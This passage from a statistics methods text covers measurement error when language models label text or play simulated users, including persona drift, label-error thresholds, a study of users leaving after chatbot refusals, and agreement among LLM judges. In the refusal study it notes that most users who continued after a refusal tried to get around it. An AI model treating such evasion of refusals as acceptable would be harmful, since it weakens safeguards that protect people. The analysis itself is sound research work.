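*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test experiments on simulated users. In such an experiment, a researcher might tell a language model to play a 30-year-old man, have it talk to one of two chatbots, and ask how satisfied it is. The persona is the same for both chatbots, but it leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from the conversation. If one chatbot discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start to play a serious athlete. The two chatbots are then talking to different simulated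 people, so a difference in satisfaction could be due to the chatbot, the person or both.

A good negative-control outcome depends on the unspecified traits that might drift, but the treatment would not affect it in a real experiment. Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about their race, citizenship, political party and ideology, among other things. A real person's race, for example, would not change with whether a chatbot praised or criticised a book. They measured drift with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two arms' shares for each answer. It is 0 if the arms give the same distribution of answers and 1 if they have no answers in common.

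For most models, they ran 100 personas through both arms 30 times each. The distances varied widely but were substantial across models and datasets. Two of the weaker models drifted very little in conversations about movies, which fits the explanation that drift comes from a model's skill at inferring a coherent person from context.

Chance alone makes this distance greater than zero. For a yes/no trait that half of the simulated users have, 30 runs in each arm would give an average distance of about 0.10 with no drift. With 5 runs, the number used for Gemini 3 Flash, it would be about 0.25. The resampling control can also provide a suitable baseline, which is the distance between two groups of repeated runs from the same arm.

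Lin and colleagues reduced the drift by asking simulated users about more traits, adding the answers to the persona and rerunning both arms with the same expanded persona. Questions closely related to the treatment and outcome worked better than general demographic details such as income and education, which sometimes made the drift worse. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had biased the original estimates, although an estimate can settle while still being biased. The method did little for GPT-OSS-20B.

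Some of the negative controls are less convincing than others. In one experiment, the treatment was a leading statement before a political survey question, and the controls included answers to other political questions. A leading statement might change a real person's answers to those too. It is less likely to change an answer about race, but race may be too weakly related to the traits that matter. In the book experiment, some models' demographic answers hardly moved while the estimated effect was still changing, so a small distance does not prove that the users stayed the same.

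The same check applies to a study that uses simulated users to measure how flattery affects people's decisions. A flattering chatbot might lead the model to play a less confident person, who would then rely more on advice. Asking each simulated user about age, education and past experience in a separate branch of the conversation would help reveal this change in persona. For reward models, the earlier comparison of length, formatting and factual claims in pairs of rewrites does the same job.

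## Testing how much label error a result can withstand

When an analyst has no trustworthy error rates and too few hand-checked texts to correct an estimate, they can still calculate how much mislabelling would overturn the result, then judge whether that much is plausible.

Suppose the outcome in the running example is whether users follow a response's advice. They follow it for 60% of the 1,800 flagged responses and 50% of the 8,200 unflagged ones, so flattery appears to add 10 percentage points. The false positives that would reduce this difference most are flagged responses whose advice users followed. If 306 of these were actually plain, the true rate would be about 52% with or without flattery. The misses that would reduce it most are unflagged responses whose advice users ignored, and 285 of these would also eliminate the effect.

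The classifier in the example makes 400 false positives and 600 misses, so less extreme errors would also be enough to make the effect zero. This would happen if users followed the advice in 65% of the false positives and 36% of the misses.

### Bounds and the sign of an effect

*Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error* (Imai and Yamamoto, 2010) developed this reasoning for an experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe. Organisers randomly assigned leaders to 148 groups that discussed public spending, and researchers wanted to know whether groups adopted their leaders' preferences. But the leaders stated those preferences about a week after the meetings. A leader who had lost the argument might report the group's decision as their own preference, which would make the error differential.

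If the analyst assumes only that the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to less than one, the bounds on the effect always include zero. On a question about roads, groups were 19 percentage points more likely to favor major roads when their leader reported that preference. The bounds on the true effect ran from −86 to +100 points.

Outside information about how common the true attribute is can narrow the bounds a great deal. In a survey before the meetings, 19% of citizens preferred major roads. Imai and Yamamoto assumed that the same share of leaders did, and that leaders reported honestly when the group's decision matched their own view. The bounds then ran from −75 to −46 points, the opposite sign from the original estimate. They call the first assumption tenuous, since leaders may differ from other citizens. An analyst studying flattery is in a better position, because they can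 estimate the share of flattering responses by reading a random sample, even if nobody can match those responses to outcomes.

They also calculated how high the miss rate and false-positive rate could be, added together, before the effect might no longer be positive. For a choice between clinics and hospitals, the estimated effect was 50 points and the limit was 14.2%. For a choice between primary and secondary education, the effect was 35 points but the limit was 24.6%. The larger effect could withstand less error because 81% of leaders said they preferred hospitals, leaving a small group whose average a few errors could change. On two other questions, the limits were 5.6% and 0.2%.

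### Refusals and whether users continue

In *RAW*, Pavel Kireyev uses a similar test to study whether users leave after a chatbot refuses a request. The data are public logs of conversations with 15 language models. The treatment is a refusal in the model's first response, as labelled by GPT-5.4-mini, and the outcome is whether the user sends another message.

The design relies on randomness in what a model writes. For example, one request for a story about characters from the film *Encanto* appeared word for word in 10 conversations with GPT-4-Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev compares refused and answered requests among prompts with some sign of risk, adjusting for each prompt's content and risk score. This estimates the ATT, the average effect of refusal on the conversations where it happened. Kireyev must still assume that nothing else about a prompt affects both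 the model's refusal and the user's persistence.

Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven, refusal significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six estimates were not distinguishable from zero. For some models, adjustment changed the estimate a lot. Refused users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points, because users with risky requests tended to leave whether or not the model refused.

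Continuing the conversation is also a poor measure of satisfaction. Among users who sent a non-empty message after a refusal, 78% repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal.

### Two thresholds

Let m1 be the share of users who continued after a labelled refusal, and μ0 the estimated share who would have continued if the model had answered. The estimated effect is m1 − μ0. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, the published results imply that m1 is about 14.1% and μ0 about 27.5%, a drop of 13.4 percentage points.

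Suppose a share ε of the labelled refusals were really answers. In the worst case, all of those users left, which made refusals look more off-putting than they are. The true refusals would then have a continuation rate of m1 / (1 − ε). This equals μ0, and the effect disappears, when

ε = 1 − m1/μ0 = 1 − 0.141/0.275 = 49%

Now suppose a share ε of the labelled answers were really refusals. In the worst case, all of those users continued, which made answers look better than they are. The true answers would have a continuation rate of (μ0 − ε) / (1 − ε), which equals m1 when

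ε = (μ0 − m1) / (1 − m1) = 0.134/0.859 = 16%

Both thresholds are shares of a labelled group, like the FDR and the FOR, so they cannot be compared directly with a published false-positive rate or miss rate.

The formulas can overstate how much label error a result can withstand because they leave out how the estimate is made. Kireyev checked the first formula by relabelling the most damaging refusals as answers and rerunning the full analysis. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo, the estimate changed sign when 17.6% of the labelled refusals had been changed, although the formula gave 31.5%. For GPT-4o on risky prompts, it changed sign at 24.5% instead of 28.9%.

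The likely reason is that the formula holds μ0 fixed. When a conversation moves from the refused group to the answered group, it also changes the estimate of what happens after an answer. Its prompt resembles other refused prompts, so the analysis gives it a large weight in that estimate.

The same weighting could make the threshold for misses too optimistic, because missed refusals can be rare among responses labelled as answers overall but common among those that count most toward μ0. Suppose a judge misses 5% of refusals and wrongly flags 1% of answers. If the model refuses a prompt 10% of the time, fewer than 1% of the responses labelled as answers are really refusals. If it refuses a prompt 90% of the time, the share is 31%, and these are the responses that count most toward μ0. The paper does not report rerunning the analysis for misses.

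### Checking with a second judge

To check whether label error was likely to cross the thresholds, Kireyev labelled the same conversations with WildGuard, an open classifier for refusals and harmful content. The next table covers the seven significant results, and its disagreement columns show how often WildGuard's label differed from the original.

| Model and prompts | Effect (points) | False-positive threshold | Disagreement on refusals | Miss threshold | Disagreement on answers | Effect with WildGuard's labels |
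|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | 24% | 9% | 9% | 8% | −1.8 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | 40% | 18% | 14% | 2% | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o, general | −7.6 | 42% | 20% | 9% | 6% | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o, risky | −2.9 | 29% | 13% | 3% | 2% | −2.1 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | 51% | 12% | 21% | 1% | −13.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | 49% | 6% | 16% | 2% | −11.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | 32% | 5% | 13% | 2% | −6.8 |

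Six of the seven effects stayed negative and significant with the new labels, though five of those six shrank by 12 to 31%. The seventh, for Vicuna-13b, stayed negative but was no longer significant. Llama-13b, the one model without chat or safety training, went from no effect to a small but significant drop of 2.4 points.

The intervals for WildGuard's labels are too narrow because they treat each user's conversations as independent. If correcting for this widened them as much as it widened the original intervals, all six effects would remain significant, though the effect for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would be only barely significant.

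An analyst can also use the disagreement between the two judges to bound the effect. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, suppose WildGuard is right every time the judges disagree, so that 6.4% of labelled refusals and 2.0% of labelled answers are wrong. The effect then lies between −20 and −11 points, where the two endpoints assume that the errors are as closely related to the outcome as possible in one direction or the other. Sampling error and the weighting problem widen that range.

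However, the rate at which two judges disagree does not determine either judge's error rate. When their yes/no labels differ, exactly one judge is wrong, but the labels don't show which, and both can be wrong when they agree. The two judges in the refusal study agreed on 89% of responses. If both were wrong on 5% of all responses, the first judge's error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 16%, depending on how much of the 11% disagreement was due to its mistakes.

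On general prompts, WildGuard classified as answers 82% of the GPT-4o-mini responses that had been labelled refusals, which suggests that the two judges used different definitions of refusal. Both judges could also mislabel partial refusals in the same way. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo, the result would change sign in the worst case if another 13% of the labelled refusals were false positives shared by both judges. That seems unlikely, but only checking the responses by hand can rule it out.

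A content filter also kept GPT-5.4-mini from labeling some conversations. WildGuard supplied those labels, so some of the riskiest conversations were labeled by only one model.

### Estimating error rates without true labels

Latent-class models go further and estimate the judges' error rates from the pattern of their verdicts, as Nakamura's method does for two human readers. The "latent class" is the true label, which nobody observes. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced the standard version in 1979 for human raters.

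Three judges can produce eight patterns of yes/no verdicts. The shares of those patterns give seven independent numbers, enough to solve for the share of responses that flatter and each judge's two error rates. This again requires that the judges do better than chance and that their errors are independent once the true label is known.

Suppose three judges each miss 30% of the 2,000 flattering responses in the running example and wrongly flag 5% of the 8,000 plain ones. The table shows how many responses each number of judges would flag if their errors were independent, and how many they would flag if all three missed the same 600 tactful responses. False positives are independent in both cases.

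| Judges who flag the response | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 687 | 1,401 |
| 2 | 939 | 57 |
| 1 | 1,461 | 1,083 |
| 0 | 6,913 | 7,459 |

From the first column of counts, the model correctly estimates that 20% of responses flatter, with a miss rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 5%. From the second, it estimates that 14% of responses flatter and that the judges miss almost none of them. It treats the 600 tactful responses as plain because no judge flagged them.

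The wrong error rates fit the shared-miss counts perfectly, so a test of the model's fit would not reveal the problem. Using them to correct one judge's estimate of the effect of flattery would raise the estimate from 0.705 to 0.90 instead of 1.0. If tactful flattery also scored 0.5 higher than blatant flattery, the corrected estimate would be only 0.72. Adding judges that tend to miss the same cases would not help.

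### Asking one model many times

A cheaper approach is to ask one model about each text several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) presents a Bayesian latent-class model for such repeated ratings, which combines the data with prior assumptions to give a range of plausible error rates. On simulated customer calls with five ratings each, the first version estimated a false-positive rate of 16% and a miss rate of 10.5%, close to the true rates of 15% and 10%, but the simulation drew the five ratings independently.

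In a later version, they tested that assumption on 52,500 judgments by seven open-weight models, which decided whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. They asked each question ten times. The useful number of ratings is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

where N is the number of ratings and r is the correlation between two ratings of the same text. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, r was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

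The original model treated this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the value based on human labels.

Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation, which raised coverage for the false-positive rate and the share of correct answers to 90% on the balanced part of the benchmark. The new model generally needs at least five ratings per text, and it assumes a particular shape for how the chance of a "yes" varies between texts. It also becomes unreliable as the correlation approaches one, the point at which the language model gives the same verdict every time and further ratings add no information.

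### How often different models share mistakes

Using different models reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten open-weight judges, which made the panel equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.391, which made its nine judges worth only 2.18 independent ones. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than three. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. About half of the shared errors came from wrongly choosing the label "contradiction," which was correct for only 16.5% of items. The latent-class model would treat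 a unanimous wrong label as correct.

Statisticians can model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) represents it as links between judges. It argues that older methods, which sort raters into groups, suit language models poorly because the models' training data, architectures and prompts overlap in many ways at once.

But any such model's answer depends partly on what it assumes about how the judges' errors are related. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if errors can be related in any way, the judges' verdicts place no limits on how common the attribute is. Any set of verdicts could have come from judges who respond in exactly the same way to flattering and plain texts, in which case the true share of flattering texts could be anything from 0 to 100%. Assuming that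 flattering texts get at least as many flags as plain ones does not help, because the two could still get equal numbers.

Outside evidence about accuracy does help, even if it gives only a minimum. Suppose earlier validations justify assuming that a judge catches at least a share a of flattering responses and correctly leaves unflagged at least a share b of plain ones. If the judge flags a share p, the true share lies between

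(p + b − 1) / b and p / a

In the running example p is 18%. If a is 60% and b is 93%, between 12% and 30% of responses flatter. These bounds hold however strongly the judge's errors are correlated with those of other judges. With several judges, the analyst can calculate bounds for each and keep the range where they overlap. In an application to toxic comments, doing this with the separate verdicts of three models gave bounds roughly half as wide as using only the number of models that flagged each comment. Chen and colleagues also extend the approach to bound a regression coefficient when the uncertain label is the explanatory variable, as it is in experiments on flattery.

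### Features of the text that nobody measured

Even with correct labels, flattering responses may differ from plain ones in warmth, length or detail. An analyst can adjust for a numerical summary of the rest of the text, such as an embedding or a list of word categories, but any summary leaves something out. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, bound the resulting bias:

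|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

The first two quantities come from the data:

- σ measures fidelity. It is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the attribute and the summary.
- ν measures overlap. It is large when the summary nearly determines whether a text has the attribute, because the few exceptions then get very large weights.

The analyst has to choose the other two, C_Y and C_D, which describe how much the omitted features would add to the prediction of the outcome and to the weights, respectively. The robustness value is the absolute value of the estimate divided by σ × ν. The omitted features cannot reverse the sign of the estimate as long as C_Y × C_D is smaller than this value.

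In the running example, the true effect is 1.0 and σ is 1. Every response has a 20% chance of flattering, so ν is 2.5. The robustness value is 1.0 / 2.5 = 0.4. If C_Y and C_D were both 0.3, the bias could be at most 0.225, and the effect would lie between 0.78 and 1.22.

A more detailed summary can make the result less robust. Suppose the summary reduces σ to 0.8 but also predicts flattery well. Given the summary, three quarters of the responses have a 2% chance of flattering and the rest have a 74% chance. Then ν rises to 6.3, and the robustness value falls to 0.2. Lin and colleagues call this the tradeoff between fidelity and overlap.

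The hard part is deciding which values of C_Y and C_D are plausible. They suggest leaving out features known to matter and measuring how much explanatory power is lost. They tried this on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, using a clinical trial as a benchmark. With posts summarised as scores on word categories, the estimated difference between the drugs was close to the trial's result. Leaving out categories such as exercise or healing lowered the bound on the effect only slightly. Masking the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" lowered it much more, but the bound stayed above zero.

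That test covers only omitted features. The 95% confidence intervals for the estimated effect were wide and included zero for every summary tried, so there was still too little data to determine the effect's sign.

In a reward-model study, length is a natural choice for this comparison. The analyst can leave length out of the summary, calculate its C_Y and C_D, and ask whether any unmeasured feature is likely to matter more than length.

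The bound assumes that the labels for the attribute itself are correct. If label errors might have raised the estimate from 0.6 to 1.0, a cautious analyst would start from 0.6, which lowers the robustness value in the running example from 0.4 to about 0.24.
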